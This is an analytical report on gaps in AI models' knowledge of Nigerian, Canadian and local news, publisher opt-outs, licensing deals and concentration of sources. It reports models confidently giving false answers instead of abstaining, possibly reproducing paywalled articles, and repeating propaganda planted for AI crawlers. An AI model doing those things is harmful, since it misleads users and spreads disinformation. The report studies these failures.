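A model that gives a wrong answer about Nigeria in Yorùbá may never have learned the fact, or it may know the fact and fail to recall it in Yorùbá. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, designed a test that separates these two failures. Native speakers at a Nigerian university wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The team also adapted the questions to the UK and the US and took the correct answers from each country's official figures. Eight models answered all the questions in all five languages. The table gives their average accuracy:

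| Language of the question | Facts about the US | Facts about the UK | Facts about Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, the models got about half the British and American questions right but only a fifth of the Nigerian ones. Language can't explain that 30-point gap, because all of these questions were asked in English. Asking the same questions in Yorùbá lowered scores by 9 points on Nigerian facts and by 22 to 24 points on British and American facts, where the models started from higher scores. One question asked for the age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 Nigerian survey. All eight models answered it correctly in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá.

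Models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when the language changes. On British and American facts, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did nearly as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their accuracy. No model got more than 31% of the questions about Nigeria right in any language. Two small models that developers had adapted to Nigerian languages scored only 15% and 11% in English.

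Afolabi and colleagues also asked questions in the Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in every language. Having to write answers in the Nigerian languages therefore did not explain the models' errors, though misreading the questions could still have caused them.

The size of the Nigerian deficit is less certain than the table suggests. One survey report published in 2025 supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, and a model whose training ended earlier could not have learned them from it. Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did no better on figures from Nigeria's 2006 census, but only three questions draw on that census.

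A larger test supports the general finding. Claude Opus 5 answered 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries and got 96% right on culture and 98% on politics, but only 26% on official statistics. Afolabi and colleagues think models miss the statistics because governments publish them in PDF tables, whereas training text is mostly prose. They also note that Afri-MCQA, an earlier benchmark of African culture, found that language was a bigger obstacle than missing knowledge.

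News publishers' opt-outs can't be the main reason for the Nigerian result. The original figures are official and public, so an opt-out could at most have removed newspaper reports that quoted them. The models also did far better on the United States, where leading news sites had the highest rate of blocking OpenAI in the 2023 factsheet. Blocking by American outlets could still have kept some information from the models. Many pages repeat American facts, so a model may be able to lose a large share of those pages before its answers get worse.

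### Canadian news without licensing deals

Canada offers a test closer to the news itself. In March 2026, no Canadian news organisation had a deal comparable to those that American and British publishers had signed. The Toronto Star's publisher, the Globe and Mail, Postmedia, the Canadian Press and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada were suing OpenAI instead. (Apple has since signed up the Globe and Mail and Postmedia for its assistant.)

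In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested what AI models knew about Canadian news. They used the social media posts of 79 national outlets to pick three top stories a day, two in English and one in French, from January 2024 to mid-February 2026, ranking stories by how many outlets covered them and how widely people shared them. They asked two models each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about all 2,267 stories, with search turned off. One question was why Rachel Notley had stepped down as leader of Alberta's NDP in January 2024.

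The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of answers about stories from before their training cut-offs. Of those answers, 92% gave no source.

"Partial knowledge" is a generous measure. Of the answers that met it, 37% from the companies' cheaper models and 48% from their flagship models were accurate. ChatGPT's cheaper model met it on 72% of stories from after its cut-off, where it could only have guessed or made up its answers. Accuracy is better evidence that the models learned the news in training, because it fell to 11% for the cheaper models and 7% for the flagships on stories from after the cut-offs.

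These stories all appeared after publishers' first big wave of opt-outs in 2023, so models kept learning about major Canadian events despite the opt-outs and without deals with Canadian publishers. Bridgman and Owen can't tell whether the knowledge came from Canadian newspapers, news agencies, Wikipedia or other pages. They also didn't compare outlets that refused crawlers with outlets that allowed them. Because they favoured stories that many outlets had covered, they tested models on the news that models are most likely to learn even if any one publisher opts out.

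### Paywalled stories and their free copies

Bridgman and Owen then turned search on and asked the cheaper models about 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven outlets. They checked whether each answer included reporting specific to the article, such as its main findings or the people it named. The first two columns of figures below come from ordinary questions about the topic, and the last comes from questions that named the outlet and asked for sources.

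| Assistant | Covered the article's own reporting | Linked to a Canadian news site | Named the outlet when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 97% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 86% |

Most of this coverage was incomplete. In 57% of all answers, the model paraphrased part of the article's reporting, and in under 2% it reproduced passages word for word.

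The models covered the reporting in 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, but with so few articles, the difference could be due to chance. Bridgman and Owen attribute the similarity mainly to competition, because agencies, aggregators and rival outlets carry most stories for free. When they asked Claude's consumer app about a Toronto Star report on a cancelled condominium project at a shopping mall, it found the facts in the magazine Toronto Life and credited them to it. In other cases, a model cited the paywalled page itself and reproduced long passages. It may have got past the paywall or found a stored copy, but the audit doesn't show which.

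Bridgman and Owen conclude that a paywall protects reporting only when no free outlet has an adequate substitute. The same reasoning applies to opt-outs.

### CBC first, French outlets far behind

When answering without search, the models rarely named a source, and when they did, it was usually one of a few outlets. Of the 761 times they attributed a claim to an outlet, they named CBC News 238 times, the Globe and Mail 93, Radio-Canada 89, the Toronto Star 10 and the Montreal Gazette once. They also recommended outlets to users 6,845 times, usually because they couldn't answer the question. CBC, the Globe and Mail and CTV News received 63% of those recommendations. Postmedia's regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver hardly appeared.

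The counts mostly reflect two companies' models, because Grok produced 95% of the attributions and Claude 71% of the recommendations. A model can also learn a fact from one paper and credit another, so the ranking does not show whose articles the models trained on. But CBC's lead shows that a publisher can be prominent in AI answers even when it is suing OpenAI and has no licensing deal.

Models left out sources about equally often in both languages, in 81% of answers about French-language stories and 82% of answers about English-language ones. But French-language outlets appeared in only 10% of the answers about French-language stories. Radio-Canada and La Presse received most of the mentions, while the Journal de Montréal, one of Quebec's most widely read papers, received 48 across all the models.

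Search may not help much. Bridgman and Owen tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude on two French-language articles. Neither assistant found the Radio-Canada article, and the Canadian Press article turned up only through an English version. Two articles are too few to measure a language gap, but the results are consistent with Suzgun and colleagues' finding that assistants did worst on Hindi news, where they often relied on English-language pages.

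Bridgman and Owen used AI throughout the audit, from design to drafting. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers, including those from OpenAI's own models, and Alibaba's Qwen graded them again. The two graders agreed more on how an answer cited its sources (0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it was accurate (0.49), so the citation figures are more reliable than the accuracy figures. The researchers checked only 100 answers by hand.

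### Five possible causes of weak coverage

A model may know little about a place for at least five reasons, and the existing studies separate only some of them.

| Possible cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Little usable text online | Afolabi and colleagues found Nigerian facts missing in every language, but can't tell scarce text from facts buried in tables |
| The language of the question | Afolabi and colleagues isolate it. The effect is large for weaker models and small for the strongest |
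| Search that favours English pages | Suzgun and colleagues saw it in Hindi. The Canadian evidence is two articles |
| Opt-outs | Neither Afolabi and colleagues nor Bridgman and Owen compared closed outlets with open ones |
| No licensing deals | Models learned major Canadian news without deals, but nobody ran the same test in a country that had them |

Afolabi and colleagues argue that online prominence can't explain models' lower scores on Nigeria, because models scored the same on the UK as on the US, which is far more prominent online. That argument is weak because the UK and the US may both have so much text about them that more makes no difference, while Nigeria has too little.

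Some of the causes can also produce one another. If a Hindi newspaper refuses search crawlers, an assistant is more likely to rely on an English page, and the search system would appear to an outside researcher to favour English. To tell whether the newspaper's refusal or the search system was responsible, the researcher would need to know whether the assistant could have opened the Hindi article.

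Licensing deals don't follow demand closely either. Brazil got its first OpenAI news deal in May 2026, although OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 50 million monthly users there.

### A council story in one paper

If one publisher opts out, AI models can still get Canada's top national stories elsewhere, because dozens of outlets report or republish them. But a town's vote to close its swimming pool may appear in only one weekly newspaper. If that paper blocks both training and search crawlers, the models have no other news report of the vote to use.

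The council's own website may still record the vote, and assistants use such sites heavily. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) describes a test in which Searchable, a company specialising in visibility in AI search, asked five assistants about crime, planning, council decisions and other local matters in 100 British towns and cities. ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. Waugh also reports that ChatGPT cited local papers 21.2% of the time and national ones 18.8%, which must rest on a different count, so the 0.9% figure should be read with caution. The general preference for official sources over local news is clearer. Only one local title, Wales Online, was among the 20 news sources ChatGPT cited most on local questions, and police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime.

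An assistant with access to the council's minutes could correctly report that the pool is closing. But suppose the weekly also discovered that the repair estimate behind the decision came from a company owned by a councillor's brother. The council has little reason to publish that, so an assistant that reads only the minutes would give the official reason for the closure and not mention that anyone had questioned it. Its answer could be accurate, but the resident wouldn't learn about the family connection, which is the most important part of the story.

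The claim that other sites repeat what publishers withhold is hard to defend for this kind of fact. The vote has at least two sources, but the family connection has only one until another outlet reports it. The regional or national press would probably cover a bigger scandal, creating more copies, but a minor finding about a small council often appears only in the outlet that first published it.

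Existing tests of models on local news can't isolate facts that only one source reported. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) contains questions about 526 American counties, including 4,662 based on local news articles and 4,000 based on local Reddit forums. A suitable question might be which consulting firm a town had hired to review its zoning. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52.5% of the news and Reddit questions right overall, and GPT-4.1 got 47.0%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

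Search raised Gemini's score by 4.3 points to 56.8% but lowered GPT-4.1's to 35.6%. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that figure compares the score with search to the 43.2% that a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored without it.

Getting about half the questions right without search is surprisingly good for obscure local facts, since models seldom learn a fact that appears in only a few documents. Many of the answers were probably on other pages too, and some may have been easy to guess. The articles date from 2020 and 2021, before publishers began refusing AI crawlers, so the missed questions mostly reflect how poorly models learned local news even when developers could collect it freely.

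### Local papers and AI companies' money

Many local papers may also opt out at once, since chains own many of them. Gannett owned most of the news sites that Nieman Lab found restricting the Internet Archive in January 2026. If such a chain owned every paper in a county and also refused AI crawlers, that one decision would block the crawlers from all of those papers' reporting.

ChatGPT receives a million prompts for local news each week, according to OpenAI's *A Different Path on Local News*. OpenAI has mostly supported small newsrooms without buying their articles. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes OpenAI's funding for AJP, an American organisation that backs non-profit local newsrooms. The first round paid for grants to 31 newsrooms and for help in building AI products. Such funding may keep a reporter at council meetings, where they can report new facts for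 models to learn, but it doesn't by itself give ChatGPT the right to use the reporter's stories.

Legal disputes can also keep chatbots from providing local papers' content. When a Poynter writer searched for Florida election news in November 2024, ChatGPT declined to provide excerpts from the South Florida Sun Sentinel because the paper was suing OpenAI. Only 32 of the first 100 links in the writer's searches went to newsrooms without OpenAI deals. The test is two years old and covers one person's searches.

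Sites that imitate local papers have good reason to stay open to crawlers. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that NPR found ChatGPT citing a network of them in about half its answers on competitive House races. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that a NewsGuard audit found partisan lookalikes in 48.2% of 168 chatbot answers about elections. Opt-outs by real papers may have made chatbots more likely to cite these sites, but chatbots could also cite them simply because they answer a voter's exact question.

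## When a missing source becomes a false answer

An assistant that cannot use the best report on a subject doesn't have to give a false answer. Suppose the town's weekly reported that councillors voted seven to five to close the swimming pool because repairs would cost £2 million. The weekly refuses all AI crawlers, and a resident asks an assistant how the council voted and why. Four things can happen:

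| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant abstains | It replies that it found no record of the vote |
| It answers correctly from another source | It takes the vote and the reason from the council's minutes |
| It repeats a second-hand version | It relies on a regional site that left out the repair estimate and gave the vote as eight to four |
| It states something false | It answers that too few people used the pool, which no source supports |

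If the model abstains, the resident doesn't get an answer but isn't misled, and a correct answer from the minutes does the resident no harm. The direct harm to truthfulness comes from second-hand versions and invented answers. A second-hand version that only leaves out the estimate does less harm than one that changes the vote.

A model's knowledge is usually measured by the share of questions it answers correctly, which doesn't capture these differences. If a model's score falls from 80% to 78% after its developer removes opted-out text, the model could be declining to answer an additional 2% of the questions or answering them falsely.

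Altered details are especially hard to count. In their audit of Canadian news, Bridgman and Owen found that 51% of the answers that covered an article's own reporting diverged from it in some way. They warn that this is not an error rate, because an answer that accurately combined other outlets' reports would also count as diverging.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give wrong answers when they could have abstained. The current version of its test has 3,000 questions on business, health, law, science, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

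wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions, not that 59% of all its answers are false.

The rates for leading models in autumn 2026 differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

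These rates determine how many false answers a gap in knowledge produces. If a model can't correctly answer a share u of questions and guesses wrongly on a share g of those, it gives false answers to a share u × g of all questions. Suppose opt-outs raise u from 20% to 22%. The two-point rise is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate | False answers before | False answers after | Increase in points |
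|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.1 |

The same loss of text adds about fifteen times as many false answers at a 59% guessing rate as at a 4% rate. The choice of model affects the number of false answers much more than the opt-outs do. A model with a 4% guessing rate that couldn't answer any question correctly would give false answers to only 4% of them, about a third of the share a model with a 59% rate gets wrong before any opt-outs.

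The calculation assumes that a model guesses as often on the newly unanswerable questions as on the old ones. The model might guess more often on the new ones, because other articles about the council and the pool would give it plausible material for a wrong answer. The test also doesn't cover news, so the rates for news could be quite different. And some wrong answers aren't guesses. A model that learned a false story from an unreliable site would repeat it, and the test would count that the same as a made-up answer.

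### Knowing more and guessing less

A model that gives more correct answers can also give more false ones. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, 79% at maximum effort. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and had a net score of 54, which implies it got about 4% wrong. Fable would answer more questions about the council correctly than Gemini, but it would also give about three times as many false answers.

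Abstaining doesn't require a large model. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, had a rate of only 8%.

Models guess partly because many tests reward it. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it launched the benchmark that grading that credits correct answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages developers to train models that attempt every question. Under that grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points, while abstaining earns nothing. Under the net score, the same guess earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8 points, so guessing raises the score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

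Developers can change the habit quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, without losing accuracy. But on the updated test, the rate rose from 50% in GPT-6 Astra to 59% in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The effort setting also matters, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort.

### The Bank of Canada's rate cut

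Bridgman and Owen's audit includes an example of a model guessing about news. The Bank of Canada cut its interest rate in June 2024. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini about the decision with search turned off, it confidently answered that the Bank had held the rate steady.

GPT-5-mini's training data ended in May 2024, so the model could not have learned about the cut even if every newspaper had let OpenAI's crawlers in. The example shows what a model may do when it lacks a fact, but not that opt-outs caused the error. The same is true of the model's false claim that flash flooding caused Calgary's water crisis in June 2024, which began when a water main burst.

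GPT-5-mini gave substantive answers on 72% of stories from after its cut-off, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate, so it was wrong about roughly half of the stories. The cheaper Grok model gave substantive answers on 88%, of which 68% were inaccurate, so it was wrong about roughly 60% of the stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave substantive answers on only 7% and declined to answer the rest. OpenAI's and xAI's flagship models also guessed less often than their cheaper ones, giving substantive answers on 24% and 41% of the stories respectively.

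Claude's caution presumably led it to withhold some correct answers. On stories from before its cut-off, it showed at least partial knowledge in 32% of answers, compared with 89% to 94% for the other three cheap models. Bridgman and Owen attribute this gap to Claude declining when uncertain, not to a lack of training data.

A fact missing because of an opt-out may produce different errors from one missing because of a cut-off. If an event happened after the cut-off, the model has no text about it or its consequences. If the fact is missing because of an opt-out, the model may still have read later articles that mention lower interest rates, and these could lead it to the right answer. In the pool story, though, later articles about an empty building might only make a wrong explanation sound more convincing.

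Fan and colleagues trained a small model without opted-out text, and it was somewhat worse at rejecting falsified claims. This result is still the closest thing to direct evidence that opt-outs cause errors.

### Whether unreliable sites fill the space

Pessimists about opt-outs predict that if reliable outlets block AI crawlers and misinformation sites mostly don't, false stories will take the place of the missing reports, rather than models just guessing.

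Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues raise this possibility but do not measure it. They cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, in which 28% of answers from 11 leading models contained false information. The prompts were based on false claims already circulating, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary questions lead to false answers. It also can't show whether the models would have done better with access to more newspapers.

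Some propagandists may be trying to fill the gap left by missing sources. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so researchers suspect they are aimed at AI systems and call the tactic "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

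Alyukov and colleagues (2025) disputed the grooming explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They asked four chatbots questions and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had covered little. They concluded that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of such "data voids", where a search finds few credible pages. The study was small, and its results probably differ from NewsGuard's in large part because the two teams chose different false claims and worded their questions differently.

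Both explanations can be partly true. A network that publishes on every subject will have pages on subjects that other sources don't cover, even if it has no influence on well-covered ones. The problem has continued, and Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported new cases in July.

If data voids are the main cause, opt-outs could make matters worse by creating more of them. But many voids exist because the story is made up. When a propaganda site invents a bribe or a battle, newspapers have no accurate report of the event to withhold. The only accurate source a chatbot can find is a correction, once someone has written one. An opt-out matters here if the outlets that debunked the story block the chatbot.

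When news is widely covered, other reputable outlets seem to replace a missing source, as they did when ChatGPT answered IPPR's questions without the BBC. The partisan sites that posed as local papers appeared in answers about individual House races, which get less coverage. This fits the data-void explanation and suggests that the risk is greatest for the local and specialised subjects where models are already weak.

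Researchers could test this more directly by collecting false claims that only one or two reputable outlets had debunked, then asking about them in assistants that those outlets block and assistants that they allow. If the blocked assistants repeated the claims more often, but did no worse on claims that dozens of outlets had debunked, opt-outs would be a likely cause.

### What broadcasters found

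Public broadcasters have run the largest tests of assistants' news answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC in which DW took part, covered 18 countries and 14 languages. The EBU was still citing the results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

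Library Learning Space breaks down the problems behind the study's headline figure of 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

EBU (2025) described the problem as systemic and not tied to any one language, market or assistant. All four assistants had high rates of significant problems, but the rates differed widely. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

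The study was a follow-up to one that the BBC published in February 2025, and the results had improved somewhat. The BBC's study is more informative about opt-outs because the BBC normally blocked AI chatbots but opened its website to them for the tests in December 2024. Its journalists still found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Access to the best source evidently didn't prevent errors in the assistants of that time, so it would be wrong to blame every mistake about a publisher's story on the publisher's block.

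The tests can't show how many errors blocking adds, because the BBC didn't ask the same questions with the blocks in place. Both rounds also predate the current models.

### When every sentence is true

An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. An assistant that relies on the council's minutes can accurately report the vote and the official reason but miss the weekly's discovery that a councillor's brother owned the company that provided the repair estimate.

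One can reasonably argue that the missing family connection is a failure of completeness, not truthfulness, and that researchers should measure completeness separately. Every answer leaves out almost everything that could be said about its subject. If omissions counted as falsehoods, no short answer would be truthful, and someone would have to decide which perspectives each answer must include. People disagree about that for political reasons, whereas they can usually agree on how a council voted.

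People learn from what an answer implies as well as what it states. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners expect a speaker to provide as much information as the conversation requires. A resident who asks why the pool closed and gets one reason will tend to assume there is no other important one. A councillor who knew about the brother and gave the same answer would be deceiving the resident. The assistant isn't hiding anything, because it never had the article, but the resident ends up with the same false impression.

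Leaving out the brother does no harm if the resident asked when the pool will close. But if the resident asked whether anyone had questioned the decision, an assistant that found nothing in the minutes might answer "no", a false answer caused by the missing source. The assistant could truthfully have said that it found no criticism in the documents it could open.

Attributing claims also makes an assistant less likely to turn one side's account into a false statement when it can't reach the other side's. For example, "The pool closed because repairs were too expensive" presents the council's explanation as fact, while "The council gave the cost of repairs as its reason" remains true whatever the weekly discovered.

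Missing perspectives are harder to judge than missing facts. Suppose a swimmers' group argues that the council let the building decay so that it could sell the land. Nobody has proved this, so an answer about why the building closed could leave it out and still be truthful. But an answer about how residents reacted would be misleading if it mentioned only supporters of the closure, because the group did make the argument, whether or not the argument is right.

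Tests that check one fact at a time will miss all of this. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, subtly legitimising conspiracy theories. Readers may also find omissions harder to spot in an AI answer than in a newspaper. Luis Jiménez of the EBU's news service complains that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences. Readers can allow for a party-owned newspaper's slant, but they usually don't know which outlets an AI assistant couldn't access.

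Researchers could measure harmful omissions if they had access to the blocked articles. Journalists who had read the weekly's reports would list the facts that should change a reader's conclusion, such as the councillor's link to the repair company. A second group would read only the assistant's answer and say whether they thought the estimate was independent. If most of them thought so, the answer would have misled them even though every sentence in it was true.

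## Who gains control over what models report as fact, and the proposed remedies

When a resident asks an assistant why the town's swimming pool closed, the answer depends on which reports the assistant can use, so whoever controls those reports has some control over what the resident believes. Critics say licensing deals give too much of this control to a few companies. They describe the deals fairly accurately, but there is little evidence that contracts determine what assistants report.

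### What epistemic power is

The philosophers Alfred Archer, Amanda Cawston, Benjamin Matheson and Machteld Geuskens argue in *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power* (2020) that epistemic power includes the ability to influence what people think, believe and know, and the ability to help others gain such influence or stop them from having it. A columnist who persuades readers that the council was right to close the pool has the first ability. The editor who decides whether to print the column has the second, and so does a company that decides whether its assistant may use the newspaper.

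Power is more than influence, since someone whose post goes viral once may change many minds without being able to do it again. Steven Lukes, in the 2005 edition of *Power: A Radical View*, treats power as a capacity that people can have without using it. By that standard, an AI company that could drop a newspaper from its answers has power over the paper's reach even if it never does so.

Market power is the ability to set prices or terms without losing much business. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have much epistemic power but sell nothing. A monopoly supplier of newsprint could overcharge every newspaper without changing what any of them reports, though it would gain epistemic power if it refused to supply papers it disliked. A remedy for market power may therefore leave epistemic power unchanged. For example, an AI company that pays a fair price for articles can still decide which ones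 its users see.

### Who can open or close a source

AI companies have the most control over what models report as fact. They choose which pages to collect, how to filter training text, which search results an assistant reads and whether it names those sources. A publisher with a deal gets its articles into the system, but the AI company decides how often to show them unless the contract promises prominence. Publishers' strongest power is to refuse access, which they can do without a deal.

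Companies that run search engines can make it harder for publishers to opt out. Few publishers can realistically block Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, cites an estimate that Googlebot did about half of all web crawling in May 2025.

Radsch (2026) reports in *AI and the Future of Independent Journalism* that Cloudflare manages about 20% of web traffic and announced in 2025 that it would block AI crawlers unless a site's owner allowed them. Owners can change the setting, so Cloudflare's power over crawlers comes from the default, which matters most on sites whose owners never think about AI. Radsch calls this private rule-making and warns that small publishers could be shut out if they can't meet Cloudflare's technical requirements for selling access.

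### Whether deals concentrate it

Critics argue that licensing deals let a small group decide what millions of people treat as fact, and that outsiders can't check its choices. The argument has four premises: few AI companies can pay for news, few publishers are worth a contract to them, the terms are secret, and users can't see what an answer leaves out.

Public deals support the premise about buyers. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 data deals of all kinds that Jia and colleagues collected, Google in six and Perplexity in three. But an AI company doesn't need a contract to report a fact, because copyright protects an article's wording, not the facts in it. Its assistant can report the council's vote from any page it can open. Contracts matter most for reporting that publishers block or put behind a paywall and that nobody else repeats.

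The premise about sellers holds better in some countries than in others. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. OpenAI has announced several deals in the United States and Britain, but its known deals in Germany, France, Spain and Norway are with one publisher each. A single contract could affect answers more in those four countries, because no other publisher there has the same arrangement.

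Licensing deals are often secret, and eight of those on Jia and colleagues' list don't even name the buyer. Secret prices mainly hurt other publishers, who can't tell how much to ask for. If a deal secretly promised a publisher prominence, it would hurt readers, who might take a paid placement for a judgement of quality. Public Knowledge says publishers may receive preferential placement, but outsiders can't tell how many contracts include it.

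The premise about users is also largely right, because assistants don't normally list relevant pages they couldn't open.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless assistants favour their partners enough to change their answers. The evidence that they do is mixed, and is stronger for Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI than for the Guardian's. Citing a partner more often changes what users learn only if the partner's report differs from the one it replaces. If ten papers report the same seven-to-five vote, the assistant's choice of which one to cite makes little difference to the resident.

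### Three replies to the critics

Assistants draw on different sources, so no single company decides what all AI users see. In IPPR's test, the BBC was missing from two assistants and came first on the other two. Defenders of the current market can cite this variety, but it helps an individual only if they use more than one assistant or know what theirs is missing.

Another reply is that news was concentrated long before AI. Many towns have only one newspaper, and a few companies own most of Britain's national press. Assistants should therefore be compared with this concentrated market, rather than an imaginary one where all outlets are equally influential. But Nielsen's comparison suggests that assistants concentrate news use more than older ways of getting news did. AI companies also add another layer of selection, because after an editor decides what a newspaper prints, the AI company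 decides whether its users hear about it.

Publishers' right to refuse is a check on AI companies, because a company that mistreats publishers may lose their reporting. The check is weak when other outlets have the same story. ChatGPT could answer questions about national news without the BBC, so the BBC's refusal did OpenAI little harm. A refusal does more harm to the AI company when the publisher has exclusives or when many publishers refuse together. Refusals also take reporting away from the assistant's users, who had no part in the dispute.

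### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl index, which Nielsen calculated for each assistant in IPPR's test, can also show how much variety people gain from having several assistants to choose from. All the shares in this example are invented. Two assistants cite the same 43 outlets but have different favourites:

| Outlet | Assistant A | Assistant B | Both, equal use | Both, A has 90% of use |
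|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet P | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Outlet Q | 5% | 40% | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| Outlet R | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 40 others, 1% each | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Index** | **1,890** | **1,890** | **1,278** | **1,670** |

For assistant A, the sum of the squared shares is

40² + 5² + 15² + (40 × 1²) = 1,600 + 25 + 225 + 40 = 1,890

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally cited outlets that would produce the same score. That number is about 5.3 for each assistant and 7.8 for the two combined, if both are used equally. People who use only one assistant don't get the added variety, and most of it disappears when nearly everyone uses assistant A.

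A deal can lower the index as well as raise it. Suppose A signs a deal with the neglected outlet Q, whose share rises from 5% to 20% while P's falls from 40% to 25%. The index drops from 1,890 to 1,290. Critics therefore have more reason to object to deals with outlets that already dominate an assistant's answers than to deals in general.

Ownership also affects the index. If one company owns P and R, it has 55% of A's citations, and the index by owner is 3,090. Even an index by owner can miss a shared source. If twenty independent papers reprint one agency report, their citations look varied but rest on the same reporter's work. Researchers would need to trace each fact to the outlet that first reported it and calculate the index separately for each subject and region.

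Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Regulators chose that threshold to assess competition between businesses, so it doesn't show when citations are too concentrated for people to be well informed.

### Developers, researchers and archives

Publishers aim most of their refusals at large AI companies, but smaller groups often suffer more. OpenAI can respond to a block by buying a licence, but a university that trains a model on Common Crawl loses the text and usually can't afford to replace it.

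Public Knowledge explains that EU rules let research organisations and cultural institutions mine text for research even if its publisher has opted out. But many can't be sure their projects qualify and find the legal risk too great. The exemption also doesn't give researchers' crawlers access to sites that block them at the network level. Public Knowledge wants American law to explicitly protect public-interest uses, including work by academics, non-profit auditors, open-source developers, libraries and archives.

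Better identification could help these groups. Websites often recognise crawlers by name, which anyone can fake. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a system in which a crawler attaches a cryptographic signature to each request. A newspaper could then admit a university or the Internet Archive while refusing companies that imitate them. But a publisher may refuse even a verified archive if it worries that AI companies will copy the archive. Libraries could ease that worry by keeping copies that people can read only on library premises, as Britain's legal deposit libraries do with much of their web archive.

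### The case for broad access to public data

Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that governments should mostly let developers train on public web pages and should regulate harmful outputs instead. He says models trained only on licensed collections such as news archives would be trained on a narrower range of human knowledge and would handle dialects, informal language and niche subjects poorly. Developers also use open government and scientific data to check whether models' answers are correct.

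Broad access would help small developers most, since they can't afford to license restricted content. It would also limit the power of large publishers, because a model could learn from thousands of outlets that no AI company would bother to make deals with.

Castro also notes that American organisations produced 40 notable foundation models in 2025, compared with three from the EU, and suggests that access to data may be one reason. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of data rules, because American companies also have far more money and computing power. His argument is mainly about personal information, and he doesn't explain who would pay for reporting. If free access leads the weekly to close, models can use its old articles but won't have any coverage of the next council scandal.

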